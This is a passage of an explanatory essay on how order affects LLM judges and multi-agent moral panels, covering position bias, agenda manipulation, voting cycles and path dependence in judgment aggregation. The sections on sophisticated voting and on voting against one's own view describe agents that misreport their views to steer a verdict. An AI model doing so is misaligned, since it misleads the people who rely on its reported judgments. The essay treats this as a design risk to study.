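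But a rubric is also a list, and its order can affect the result. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on two kinds of list. The first was the list of possible scores, each with a description of what deserves it. They rotated a five-point list so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge that responded only to the descriptions would choose each position 20% of the time. When judging news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time and the last 17%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose the positions almost equally often.

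The second kind was the list of criteria in a prompt that asked for several scores at once, such as coherence and relevance. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on the five-point scale. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 combinations of judge, dataset and criterion.

These differences can change which answer wins. For each prompt, the researchers ranked four candidate answers using the usual order of score options, then again using scores averaged over the rotated orders. Depending on the judge and dataset, the top answer changed for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only have broken ties, because a single reading gives whole-number scores, so several candidates can easily share the highest.

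On the promise panel, the judge might score each statement for its attention to the stranger's injury, its treatment of the friend's claim and its consistency with similar cases. Listing a criterion first may raise or lower its score. The ranking stays the same if this shift is equal for every statement, but if it is larger for some than for others, the order of the criteria can favour one moral theory. Swapping the two statements would not remove that effect, because the criteria stay in the same order both times.

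Telling the judge to ignore the order of the score options made almost no difference. Giving it worked examples of a very low and a very high score reduced the position effect by about a third. Averaging over different orders was the most reliable way to bring scores closer to human ratings. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement from ten, and five gave 87%. Repeating one order ten times gave only 8%.

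### What each remedy loses

Position bias in pairwise judging has three main remedies. The table applies each to the worked example, where A wins 80% of the time when shown first and 40% when shown second. It assumes that the judge's two readings are independent.

| Remedy | Result in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Declare a tie unless both orders agree | A wins 32%, B wins 12%, tie 56% | many cases left undecided |
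| Average both orders, or choose an order at random | A wins 60% | understates strong preferences |
| Estimate the bias and remove it | A wins 62% | needs more data and a correct model |

To be cautious, Zheng and colleagues declared a tie unless the judge chose the same answer in both positions. This rule requires judging each pair twice and may discard correct verdicts. LLMBar, one of the sets of comparisons that Soumik used, pairs a clearly better answer with one that has superficially attractive flaws, so every tie counts as a mistake. On MT-Bench, where people sometimes rated the answers as equal, the rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with them by 4.7 points.

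A tie also leaves a moral panel without a verdict, and the rule for breaking it can favour one side. If the panel treats a tie as "permissible", the consequentialist needs to win only one of the two readings, while the Kantian has to win both. Reporting that the judge's choice depended on the order would be fairer and would give useful information about how close the case was.

**Averaging.** If the designer can't have the judge read every pair in both orders, choosing the order at random gives the same win rate on average over many cases, though order can still bias the verdict in any single case. Averaging over the two orders also pulls strong preferences towards 50% when the bias is large. In the worked example the shift is only two points. But suppose a judge would choose A 95% of the time without bias, and has a bias as strong as Haiku's on the news summaries. A would win nearly always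 in the later position and about 15% of the time in the earlier one, for an average of only 57%.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan et al., 2026) corrects for position bias statistically, giving each answer a score and each judge its own position-bias term. The log-odds that a judge chooses an answer are that answer's score minus its opponent's, plus the judge's bias if the answer comes first or minus the bias if it comes second. This is the earlier simple model, with *d* as the difference between the two scores.

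Because the scores link different comparisons, the method can sometimes estimate the bias without showing any pair in both orders. Suppose the judge compares the consequentialist (C) with the Kantian (K), the Kantian with the contractualist (T), and the contractualist with the consequentialist, with the first-named statement first each time. The three log-odds are *C* − *K* + *b*, *K* − *T* + *b*, and *T* − *C* + *b*. Adding them cancels the scores and leaves 3*b*. This works only if a single score for each statement can describe the judge's preferences, which it could not if the judge preferred C to K, K to T, and T to C whatever the order.

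Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 language models. In one test, they used five order-sensitive judges and showed 95% of the pairs in one direction. They then added eight artificial judges that chose purely by position. Methods that ignored order became less accurate at predicting human preferences, while *DIAL* stayed stable.

The promise panel would produce far less data. With one judgment in each order, the designer knows only whether the judge was consistent, and can't calculate *d* or *b*. Estimating them takes many judgments of the same pair at a temperature above zero, or judgments of many different cases. Pooling cases assumes the bias is the same in all of them, and the conflicting results for GPT-4o mini are a reason to doubt that.

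Any of these methods should also let the judge declare a tie. If it must pick a winner, a 50–50 split could mean that it finds the arguments equally good every time, or that it has a definite preference that changes from run to run. Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove that we can't infer from forced choices alone how often the judge would have declared a tie.

None of the three remedies removes other biases. In Soumik's experiment, four of the five judges strongly preferred answers formatted with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. Swapping the answers doesn't cancel this preference, because the formatting moves with the answer, and a statistical correction for position would include it in *d*. The simplest protection is to give all the agents' statements the same format.

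### Why a debate has to be run again

A swap test works because neither answer depends on the other. The judge reads the same words in both orders, so *d* stays the same and only the sign of *b* changes. In a round-robin debate, speakers respond to earlier turns, so the experimenter can't simply rearrange the turns.

The alternative is to run the debate again with the Kantian speaking first, but then the agents write different arguments. Let *d*₁ be the judge's preference for the consequentialist given the arguments from the first debate, and *d*₂ its preference given those from the second. The log-odds that the consequentialist wins are *d*₁ + *b* in the first and *d*₂ − *b* in the second. Half the difference between them is now

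*b* + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2

If the consequentialist wins 80% of debates when it speaks first and 40% when it speaks second, this quantity is still about 0.90. But it could come entirely from the judge's position bias, entirely from the change in the arguments, or from both, and the two could work in opposite directions. The same uncertainty applies to judges that favour the closing side.

A designer who only wants to know how much the order affects the verdict can compare repeated runs in each order, without separating the judge's position bias from the opening speaker's influence on the discussion. Separating them matters for choosing a remedy, because correcting the judge's bias won't help if the opening speaker gained its advantage by setting the topics the others discussed.

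Simultaneous turns make the separation possible. If the agents write each round without seeing one another's statements for that round, the experimenter can swap the statements within every round while keeping the rounds in sequence. Every reply still comes after the argument it answers, and the judge reads the same words in both versions. Any consistent difference between its judgments of the two versions must then come from how it reads them.

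## How the order of votes can decide which option wins

The order of votes can change a verdict without changing anyone's opinion, unlike speaking order and position bias, which work by changing what an agent or a judge thinks.

Suppose the promise panel has three options:

- **A:** she could break the promise, and she owes her friend nothing.
- **B:** she could break it, but she must pay for the van.
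- **C:** she should have kept it.

The consequentialist ranks them A, B, C because helping the stranger did the most good, and paying for the van would only move money around, at some trouble to everyone. The contractualist ranks them B, C, A because the friend could reasonably object to bearing the whole cost, which makes leaving him with the bill worse than keeping the promise. The Kantian ranks them C, A, B, with paying last because it would treat a promise as something people can buy their way out of.

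If the agents vote on two options at a time, every vote is two to one.

| Vote | Winner | Who votes for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | consequentialist, Kantian |
| B against C | B | consequentialist, contractualist |
| C against A | C | contractualist, Kantian |

So the panel prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it. The panel has no consistent ranking even though each agent does.

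Now suppose the designer runs a knock-out, in which the panel votes between two options and then between the winner and the third. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it is between B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it is between A and C, C wins and then loses to B. The last option to enter always wins, because the only option that could beat it has already been eliminated. Whoever sets the order can therefore pick the verdict, and C's win rate is 100% under one agenda and 0% under the other two.

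A knock-out also hides the problem. If A beats B and then C beats A, the panel never votes on B against C, so the record doesn't show that a majority prefers B to C.

Cycles occur only when agents disagree in a particular way. If three agents ranked three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 5.6%, would produce a cycle. Cycles can't arise if the options lie on a single scale and each agent prefers options closer to its own favourite. Here the options run from lenient (A) to strict (C), with B in the middle, and only the Kantian violates this condition, by ranking B last. If it ranked them C, B, A instead, B would beat both of the others and would win the knock-out in any order.

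### Sincere and sophisticated voting

So far, each agent has voted sincerely, choosing whichever of the two options it prefers in each vote. An agent that knows the agenda and the others' rankings might do better by looking ahead. Robin Farquharson, who with Duncan Black pioneered the study of voting order, called this sophisticated voting. Horan explains in *Agendas with Priority* that sophisticated voters work backwards from the last vote, where they have no reason to vote against their real preference.

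Suppose the first vote is between A and B, and the winner then faces C. A would lose to C, but B would beat C. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between C and B, and a majority prefers B. Only the consequentialist has to change its vote. It prefers A to B, but voting for A would lead to C, its least favourite option, so it votes for B and B wins.

| First vote | Comes in last | Winner, sincere voting | Winner, sophisticated voting |
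|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
| A against C | B | B | A |

Under sophisticated voting, the winner is the option that would have lost the first vote if everyone had voted sincerely. The designer can still make any option win, since each wins under one of the three agendas, but now has to know how the agents will vote. A designer who wants C and puts it last will get B if the agents look ahead.

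### When an option is safe

Parliaments call the knock-out the amendment procedure. It is common in the United States, the United Kingdom, Finland and Switzerland, according to *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (Yang, 2025). Many other European countries, including Germany and Denmark, use the successive procedure, in which members vote on whether to approve each option in turn. Voting ends when they approve one. If they reject all but the last option, that option wins by default.

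A designer could easily build the successive procedure into a moral panel without noticing, by asking the agents "Was it permissible without conditions?", then "Was it permissible if she paid?", and recording "wrong" if they say no to both.

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other in a two-way vote. With sincere voting, it wins the amendment procedure from any position, because it beats whatever it meets, but it can lose under the successive procedure. In one of Yang's examples, three voters rank four options *a b c d*, *d a b c* and *b c a d*. Option *a* beats each of the others by two to one. Suppose *a* comes up first. A sincere voter approves it only if it is better than everything still to come, and only the first voter ranks it that way. The panel rejects *a* and then approves *b*. With sincere voters, a Condorcet winner is sure to win under this procedure only if it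 comes last or second to last. No option before it can win approval, because a majority prefers the Condorcet winner, which is still to come. In second-to-last place, it then has to beat only the final option.

Voters who think ahead avoid that danger. Barberà and Gerber (2017), in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*, assume that voters have strict rankings, know one another's rankings and work backwards from the final vote. They prove that under both procedures, the order makes no difference if and only if one option beats each of the others.

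| Procedure | Condorcet winner, sincere voting | Condorcet winner, sophisticated voting |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | safe in any order | safe in any order |
| Successive | safe in either of the last two places | safe in any order |

When no option beats all the others, the successive procedure gives the agenda setter more choice than the amendment procedure. Miller showed in 1977 that, under the successive procedure with foresighted voters, simple majorities and no ties, the setter can make any option in the top cycle win. An option is in the top cycle if a chain of majority wins leads from it to every other option, as when it beats a second option that beats a third. Banks showed in 1985 that the amendment procedure allows only a narrower set of winners. Barberà and Gerber extended both results to every majority quota.

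Intuitively, their version of the amendment result means that the setter can make an option win only if other options deter its rivals. The favoured option must beat every deterrent, and each rival must lose to at least one deterrent. The deterrents must also form an order in which each beats all those after it.

Barberà and Gerber give an example with four options, in which three voters have these rankings:

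| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | Y, X, W, Z |
| 2 | W, Z, Y, X |
| 3 | Z, Y, X, W |

Every voter prefers Y to X, but if the successive procedure takes the options in the order X, W, Z, Y, the voters knowingly choose X. Working backwards, they can see that they would approve Z rather than get Y, and so would approve W rather than get Z. The first vote is therefore in effect between X and W, and X wins it by two to one.

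Under the amendment procedure, no voting order can make X win if the voters look ahead. X beats only W, so only W could deter a majority from choosing Y over X, and W loses to Y. But some orders can still make X win if people vote sincerely, choosing the option they prefer in each vote. Suppose Y faces Z first, the winner faces W, and the winner of that vote faces X. Then Z beats Y, W beats Z, and X beats W.

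### How far a series of votes can wander

With three or four options, there is a limit to how bad the result can be. McKelvey showed that this limit can disappear when the options are points in a space of two or more dimensions, because a series of majority votes can lead from almost any point to almost any other. He showed this first in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) and then, with weaker assumptions, in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979).

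Suppose three agents are setting a hospital's policy for allocating scarce ventilators. They have to decide how many priority points to give health workers and how many to give younger patients. Their ideal policies, with the health workers' points listed first, are (10, 10), (20, 10) and (15, 19). Each agent prefers whichever policy is closer to its ideal. The table gives the distance from each policy to each agent's ideal.

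| Policy | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: (15, 13) | 5.83 | 5.83 | 6.00 | |
| (15, 7.1) | 5.78 | 5.78 | 11.90 | agents 1 and 2 |
| (25, 12.7) | 15.24 | 5.68 | 11.82 | agents 2 and 3 |
| (4.5, 24.1) | 15.13 | 20.95 | 11.67 | agents 1 and 3 |

Each change passes by two to one because two agents gain a little while the third loses a lot. After three votes, every agent likes the policy much less than the one the panel started with. McKelvey notes that an agenda of two-way votes can even lead to options that everyone considers worse than some alternative.

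The 1979 theorem assumes that preferences vary smoothly across the space and that no two voters share the same preferences in any region of it. Three copies of a model with identical instructions would probably violate the second assumption, and two identical agents on a panel of three would win every vote. The theorem also shows only that a damaging agenda exists. The proposals in the table are precisely placed. A panel is much easier to move towards the middle of its members' positions than away from it, so an agenda that nobody designed to do damage will probably end near the centre.

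Most moral panels choose among a few verdicts rather than from a continuous range of options, so the theorem is less relevant to them. It would matter more for agents that negotiate a policy's wording or numbers through repeated amendments.

### The flying club

In the 1970s, two members of a large American flying club had a chance to use these ideas. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes how the club was to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about those that remained.

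The agenda was designed to produce one member's favorite fleet, and only that member knew this. The club adopted the agenda and chose that fleet. Plott (1986) later pointed out in *Dimensions of Parallelism* that this doesn't prove the agenda worked. The theory behind it was untested, and the designer knew little about what the other members wanted, so the club might have picked the same fleet anyway.

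After the meeting, the researchers collected members' preferences with a questionnaire and gave similar ones to people in a laboratory. They used letters of the alphabet instead of aircraft and paid each participant according to which letter the group chose. Any changes they made to the preferences were meant to make it harder to influence the result through the agenda. Changing the agenda while keeping the preferences fixed changed the groups' decisions. Plott had "little doubt" about the effect in the laboratory, but thought that applying it to the club required assuming that the members' preferences were close to those in the experiment and that the members voted on them in the same way as the participants.

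Whether people vote sincerely seems to depend on experience. Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, had committees vote through a fixed series of two-way choices. Participants voted sincerely at first and looked ahead more with practice. Repeated meetings with the same preferences encouraged foresight more than announcing how many voters there were of each type. An agenda that steers inexperienced voters to a particular outcome can therefore fail with a committee that has seen it before.

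In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy studied committees that voted on a series of separate proposals rather than rival options. Members traded votes, which helped the early proposals, even when a chair chose the order for personal advantage. Members did little to punish these chairs, because chairs also returned favours more often than other members did. Agents that rule on several cases in one conversation might trade votes in the same way if they remember who supported whom. Starting a new conversation for each case would prevent this.

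### Can one model's preferences form a cycle?

In the promise panel, the cycle came from combining three consistent rankings. A single judge model's choices could also form a cycle if it compares the statements two at a time. The winner of the knock-out would then depend on the order of the comparisons, even with no other voters.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models for this: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models read pairs of one-sentence descriptions of bad behaviour and chose the morally worse one. Each description violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of principles with six sets of descriptions of varying severity, each in both presentation orders, which gave 12 complete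 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

The researchers measured how firm each choice was from the probability that the model assigned to answering "1" or "2", so they didn't have to rerun the questions. They tested each set of 21 probabilities in three ways.

| Test | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking predicts the more probable answer for every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking predicts every answer with a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
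| A mixture of consistent rankings could produce the probabilities | 13 of 60 |

In 24 of the 60 sets, no single ranking fitted the models' choices. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the first test in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in six. DeepSeek passed the first test in nine sets but the second in none, so its choices usually fitted a single ranking but showed only weak preferences.

The first test is hard to pass. Only about 0.24% of the possible patterns of choices among seven options are free of cycles, so a 60% pass rate means the models were far more consistent than chance. Each set contains 35 trios, and one reversed pair can make the whole set fail. A panel with three options has only one trio, so it would run into a cycle less often. But some models' choices had barely any structure. When the researchers averaged Llama's choices over all 12 sets, 11 of the 35 trios formed cycles, compared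 with the roughly nine that coin tosses would produce.

Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the model's ranking, or the cycles that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, a woman who swerved her car to run over a squirrel ranked as the worst of the seven in one order. In the reverse order, she ranked as the second least bad, and the worst was a man who cancelled a blind date as soon as he saw the woman he was meeting.

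All five models answered without any reasoning. A judge that writes out its comparison first might be more consistent, or might just produce better explanations for the same choices. The test also used different kinds of wrongdoing rather than rival verdicts on one case, so we can't infer from the 24 failures in 60 how often a judge's choices among the promise panel's three statements would form a cycle.

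### Cycles that come from position alone

A judge with a consistent ranking can still appear to have cyclic preferences if it favours whichever statement comes first. Suppose the judge slightly prefers A to B and B to C, by 0.3 in log-odds each time, and so prefers A to C by 0.6. Suppose it also has a bias of 0.90 towards the first statement, as in the worked example for pairwise judging.

| Shown first | Shown second | Log-odds of choosing the first | More probable choice |
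|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 | A |
| B | C | 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 | B |
| C | A | −0.6 + 0.9 = 0.3 | C |

A cycle caused by position bias looks just like the one on the promise panel, but it disappears when the judge reads each pair in both orders and the designer averages the log-odds. If a cycle remains after that, position bias isn't the cause.

Position bias can create a false ranking as easily as a false cycle. If the judge always picked the first statement and the designer showed A before B, B before C and A before C, the results would give the ranking A, B, C. Reversing every pair would reverse the ranking. This may explain the near-complete reversal in Grok's squirrel set.

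Cycles can also arise by chance. If three statements are equally good and an unbiased judge picks between each pair at random, the choices will form a cycle a quarter of the time. With a bias of 0.90 and the pairs arranged as in the table, this rises to 38%. With a bias as strong as Claude Haiku 4.5 showed on news summaries, the rate would be about 97%.

In a knock-out, the designer also has to decide whether the current winner or the new challenger appears first. With three equally good statements and a bias of 0.90, this choice has a large effect.

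| Statement | Chance of winning, current winner shown first | Chance of winning, challenger shown first |
|---|---|---|
| First in the opening pair | 51% | 21% |
| Second in the opening pair | 21% | 8% |
| Brought in last | 29% | 71% |

### Whether agents look ahead

A judge model that sees only two statements and a request to choose between them can't vote with foresight, because its input doesn't include the rest of the agenda. The analysis of sincere voting therefore applies to it, and if its preferences form a cycle, the statement that enters the knock-out last has the advantage.

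Agents that cast their own votes are harder to predict. They may know the whole agenda, and after a few rounds of discussion they will also know one another's views. The promise panel could be used to test how they vote. With A against B first and C last, a sincere consequentialist votes for A and a foresighted one votes for B. The designer could run this vote many times, with and without telling the agents what comes next, and see whether the consequentialist's vote changes. An agent that faces the agenda only once might vote sincerely, as Eckel and Holt's participants did at first, but language models are also trained on a good deal of text about strategy, so this isn't a safe assumption.

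Even where foresight leads to a better result, it would make a moral panel's voting record misleading. A consequentialist that votes for B to block C is no longer reporting its moral view, and a reader would think that its theory favours paying for the van. If the designer wants to know what each theory implies, it makes sense to tell the agents to vote for the option they think is right, or to keep the later votes out of their input.

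### Comparing every pair

The simplest remedy is to vote on every pair of options. Three options need three comparisons, only one more than in a knock-out, to find out whether the winner would have lost to an option it wasn't compared with. The difference grows with the number of options. Seven options need 21 comparisons instead of six, or 42 if a judge reads every pair in both orders.

If one option beats all the others, the panel can adopt it, and the order of the comparisons makes no difference. Counting wins can't settle a cycle like the one in the promise case, where A, B and C each win once. The panel could pick one at random or hand the decision to someone else, but reporting the cycle is probably most informative, because readers then learn that whichever verdict the panel chose, a majority of the agents would prefer another.

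Averaging over more cases can hide a cycle. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all its sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable moral ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Averaging can also create a cycle from two sets of choices that are each consistent, much as majority voting does with the three agents. A designer should therefore average the two presentation orders for one case, to cancel position bias, but test for cycles before pooling different cases.

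Requiring a larger majority does not reliably prevent agenda manipulation either. Barberà and Gerber show that no agenda setter can change the result for the widest range of voter preferences when a simple majority is enough to win. When manipulation is possible, though, no single threshold always minimizes it.

### Rules that need no sequence

Agents can also rank all the options at once. The Borda count gives each option points for its place in each ranking. With four options, first place earns three points, second two, third one and last none. In the four-option example, Y gets six points, Z five and W four. X comes last with three, although it could win under the right agenda.

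The Borda count also produces a three-way tie on the promise panel, since each option comes first, second and third once. It gives whoever writes the list of options a new way to influence the result. If the designer of the four-option vote had left out W and X, neither of which could have won the count, Z would have beaten Y by two votes to one.

Approval voting, where agents mark every option they find acceptable, requires neither a ranking nor a sequence of votes, but agents still have to read the options in some order. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026), in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, model voters who approve an acceptable option only if they prefer it to every option they have already seen. Suppose two of five voters prefer *a*, three prefer *b*, and all five find both acceptable. If everyone sees their own favourite first, each approves only that one and *b* wins three to two. If everyone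 sees *a* first, the two who prefer it approve only *a*, while the other three approve both, so *a* wins five to three.

Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove that with such voters, no approval-based rule is immune to presentation order unless it ignores the votes. Showing the options in random order helps on average but doesn't protect any single decision. Unlike the organiser of a human vote, the designer of a simulation can avoid this problem by showing each option to a fresh copy of the agent in a separate prompt. Each copy then has no earlier option to compare with, though judging what is acceptable may be harder without seeing the alternatives.

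## How the order of sub-questions can reverse a conclusion

A panel can also split a case into smaller questions and build its verdict from the answers. As with votes between options, the order can then reverse the verdict without changing anyone's mind. Suppose the promise panel votes on three statements:

- **P:** The act broke a promise.
- **Q:** Breaking a promise here is wrong.
- **R:** The act was wrong because it broke a promise.

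All three agents agree that R is true exactly when P and Q are both true. The Kantian accepts all three statements. The consequentialist accepts only P, because it thinks the stranger's need justified breaking the promise. The contractualist accepts only Q. It reads the promise as having an unspoken exception for emergencies, so it thinks she didn't break it, but it would have condemned her if the promise had covered emergencies.

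| Agent | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian | yes | yes | yes |
| Consequentialist | yes | no | no |
| Contractualist | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

In the discursive dilemma, each agent's answers are consistent with one another, but the majority's answers are not. Its legal version, the doctrinal paradox, comes from Kornhauser and Sager's work on how courts with several judges reach decisions. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) gives an example in which judges must rule for the plaintiff if there was a contract and the defendant breached it. Two of the three judges find a contract and two find a breach, but only one finds both. According to *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017), the problem arose in *Arizona v. Fulminante*, a US Supreme Court case about an allegedly coerced confession.

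### When earlier answers bind later ones

In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, List (2004) studied groups that take linked questions one at a time and treat each answer as settled. List calls this a priority-to-the-past process. If the statements accepted so far imply an answer to the next question, the group records that answer, whatever its members think. Otherwise it decides in its usual way, such as by majority vote. Courts that follow precedent work roughly like this, as do governments that would lose credibility by reversing a commitment.

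The promise panel can consider its three statements in six orders. In each order, majority votes decide the first two answers, and the third follows from them.

| Order | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Agent whose views match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | P: yes | Q: yes | R: yes | Kantian |
| Q, P, R | Q: yes | P: yes | R: yes | Kantian |
| P, R, Q | P: yes | R: no | Q: no | consequentialist |
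| R, P, Q | R: no | P: yes | Q: no | consequentialist |
| Q, R, P | Q: yes | R: no | P: no | contractualist |
| R, Q, P | R: no | Q: yes | P: no | contractualist |

The panel accepts R in the two orders where R comes last and rejects it in the other four. In every order, the panel overrules its own two-to-one majority on the last statement.

The panel's reasons also differ across the four orders in which it rejects R. In two of them it finds that she broke a promise but that this wasn't wrong, and in the other two it finds that she never broke a promise. The difference matters if the panel applies its findings to later cases.

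A group can even overrule a unanimous vote. In an example that List adapts from the philosopher Philip Pettit, three members of a government vote on spending. Each wants to spend more on a different pair of areas from education, health care and defence, so each increase has majority support. Nobody wants to raise taxes, but everyone agrees that all three increases together would require it. If the government rules out a tax rise first and then approves the increases for education and health care, it must reject the one for defence. If it votes on taxes last, it approves all three increases and must then raise taxes despite every member's opposition.

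The promise panel runs a similar risk if it votes on the rule that connects R to P and Q. Of the 24 possible orders, six put the rule last. By then the panel has accepted P and Q and rejected R, so it must reject a rule that every agent accepts. A designer can prevent this by fixing the rule in the instructions.

### Why groups can't rule this out

List proves that two orders can lead to opposite answers on a statement if and only if one consistent set of the group's initial views implies the statement and another implies its negation. On the promise panel, majorities accept P and Q, which together imply R, but a majority rejects R.

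A weaker kind of path dependence can occur when the group holds consistent views but doesn't accept everything that follows from them. One order may then lead it to accept a statement that another order leaves undecided. A single agent can avoid both kinds by being consistent and accepting what its views imply, though language models may not manage this.

For groups, consistent members are not enough. List shows that no method of combining votes can guarantee the same result in every order while meeting three conditions:

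- **Universal domain.** Agents may hold any combination of views, provided each agent is consistent and has an answer to every question.
- **Anonymity.** Only the number of votes counts, not who casts them.
- **Completeness.** The process always ends with a yes or no to every question.

The theorem applies when the questions include at least two independent statements and their conjunction, "P and Q". It also assumes that the group decides each statement from the votes on that statement alone, using the same rule for every statement and its negation.

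The promise panel proves the result for three agents. If order made no difference, the panel's answers would have to match the votes on each statement taken separately. P, Q and "not R" each have two votes out of three, so an anonymous rule must treat them alike. If it accepts all three, the answers are contradictory. If it rejects all three, it must, by completeness, accept R while rejecting P and Q, which is also a contradiction.

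The theorem says only that some combinations of views cause trouble. Suppose each of three agents independently accepts P with a probability of 60%, and Q with the same probability. The dilemma arises only when one agent accepts both, one accepts only P and one accepts only Q. The probability of this is

6 × 0.36 × 0.24 × 0.24 = 12.4%

The panel accepts R 42.0% of the time when R comes last and 29.5% of the time otherwise. This difference, 12.4 percentage points after rounding, is also the order swing.

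Adding agents can make the problem much worse. With 101 agents and the same probabilities, a majority usually accepts each of P and Q, but only about 36% of agents accept both, so the dilemma arises about 96% of the time. If each agent instead has an 80% chance of accepting each premise, about 64% accept both and the dilemma almost disappears. In *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, Liu and Xia (2021) prove a general version of this contrast. Under mild conditions, the worst-case probability of the paradox is zero, shrinks towards zero as the group grows, or stays well above zero however large the group is. Their result allows agents' underlying views to be correlated but requires the random variation in their votes to be independent.

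### Voting against your own view

Whoever sets the order of the sub-questions can steer the result, as in a knock-out tournament. Fixing the order in advance prevents this, but agents still have a reason to vote dishonestly.

Suppose the order is P, Q, R. The consequentialist believes P, but if it votes against P, it joins the contractualist in a majority and R fails. The contractualist could block R in the same way by voting against Q.

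The Kantian has a similar incentive to vote dishonestly when the order is R, P, Q. It can't get R accepted, and if it votes honestly, the panel ends up rejecting the principle in Q. If it denies that she broke a promise, the panel rejects P, and Q then passes by majority vote. A Kantian that gave priority to the principle might misreport the facts to protect it, although Kant held that lying is wrong.

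List proves that if order makes no difference for a given set of views, no single agent can gain by misreporting its own views. The proof assumes that extra votes for a statement never cause the group to reject it, and that an agent prefers one outcome to another only if the preferred outcome matches its views better on at least one question. The converse is false, because an outcome may depend on the order even when no agent can change it alone.

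### Ways out and what they cost

List considers dropping each of the three conditions in turn.

| Condition dropped | Method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | require unanimity or a large majority | the panel may leave questions unanswered |
| Anonymity | let one agent decide every question | the other agents' votes don't count |
| Universal domain | rely on agents' views having a common structure | the designer must impose the structure or hope for it |

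Under a unanimity rule, the promise panel would answer none of its three questions, because the agents disagree on all of them. On bigger panels, requiring a large majority is less demanding than requiring unanimity. With *m* pairs, each made up of a statement and its negation, requiring support from more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of the agents is enough to prevent contradictory outcomes. The promise panel has three pairs, so the threshold is more than two-thirds, which on a panel of three means everyone.

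Requiring a large majority doesn't remove the weaker kind of path dependence. Suppose seven agents need five votes to accept or reject a proposition. Three accept both P and Q, two accept only P and two accept only Q. P and Q each get five votes and pass, so the panel accepts R if R comes last. If R comes first, it gets three votes for and four against, and the panel leaves it undecided.

Letting one agent decide is hard to justify on a panel whose purpose is to consider several moral theories. If the deliberation doesn't change that agent's views, the designer could get the same verdict by running the agent alone.

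The third solution depends on what List calls unidimensional alignment. It must be possible to order the agents on a line, such as from strict to lenient, so that for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of agents, the majority then agrees with the middle agent on every statement, so the panel is consistent because that agent is.

The promise panel doesn't meet this condition. The votes on P and Q would put the Kantian in the middle, but the Kantian is the only agent that accepts R, so it would have opponents on both sides. If the contractualist rejected Q as well as P, the agents would line up as Kantian, consequentialist, contractualist. Every order of the sub-questions would then produce the consequentialist's answers, which are yes to P and no to Q and R.

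A designer could force alignment by forbidding certain combinations of views, but that would defeat much of the purpose of the panel. List suggests that alignment could also arise if the agents came to agree on what they disagree about. There is only weak evidence that discussion between language models produces this kind of agreement. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports 1,980 five-agent discussions on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. The agents matched people on the quality of the process, but discussion produced only small gains on an index of shared reasoning, mostly on tractable questions rather than ethically contested ones. The index doesn't measure alignment directly, so panels may do better or worse on List's condition.

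The problem remains when people are asked for numbers instead of yes or no. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes three experts who estimate a country's productivity, employment and GDP, where GDP is productivity times employment. Their median estimates are €106,000 per worker, 26 million workers and a GDP of €2,900 billion, but multiplying the first two gives €2,756 billion. Averages are inconsistent too. A moral panel would face the same difficulty if it scored the probability of a harm, its severity and the expected harm.

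The agents could instead choose between complete sets of answers. Dietrich and List point out that a group always gets a consistent result if it adopts the most commonly submitted set, or the one with the smallest total distance from the members' sets. On the promise panel, both methods produce a three-way tie. Every agent submits a different set, and each set differs from each of the other two by two answers, for a total distance of four. Rejecting all three statements would also be consistent, but its total distance is five.

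### Changing which questions the panel answers

Someone can also change a conclusion by choosing the questions rather than their order. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) gives the example of a central bank chair who wants the board to conclude that prices will rise.

| Member | Will prices rise? | Will the economy grow? | Does growth imply rising prices? |
|---|---|---|---|
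| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | no | yes | yes |

The chair removes the first question and asks the other two. Both pass, whichever is asked first, and together they imply that prices will rise. On the promise panel, a designer who wanted to condemn the act could ask only about P and Q, then write the conclusion into the report.

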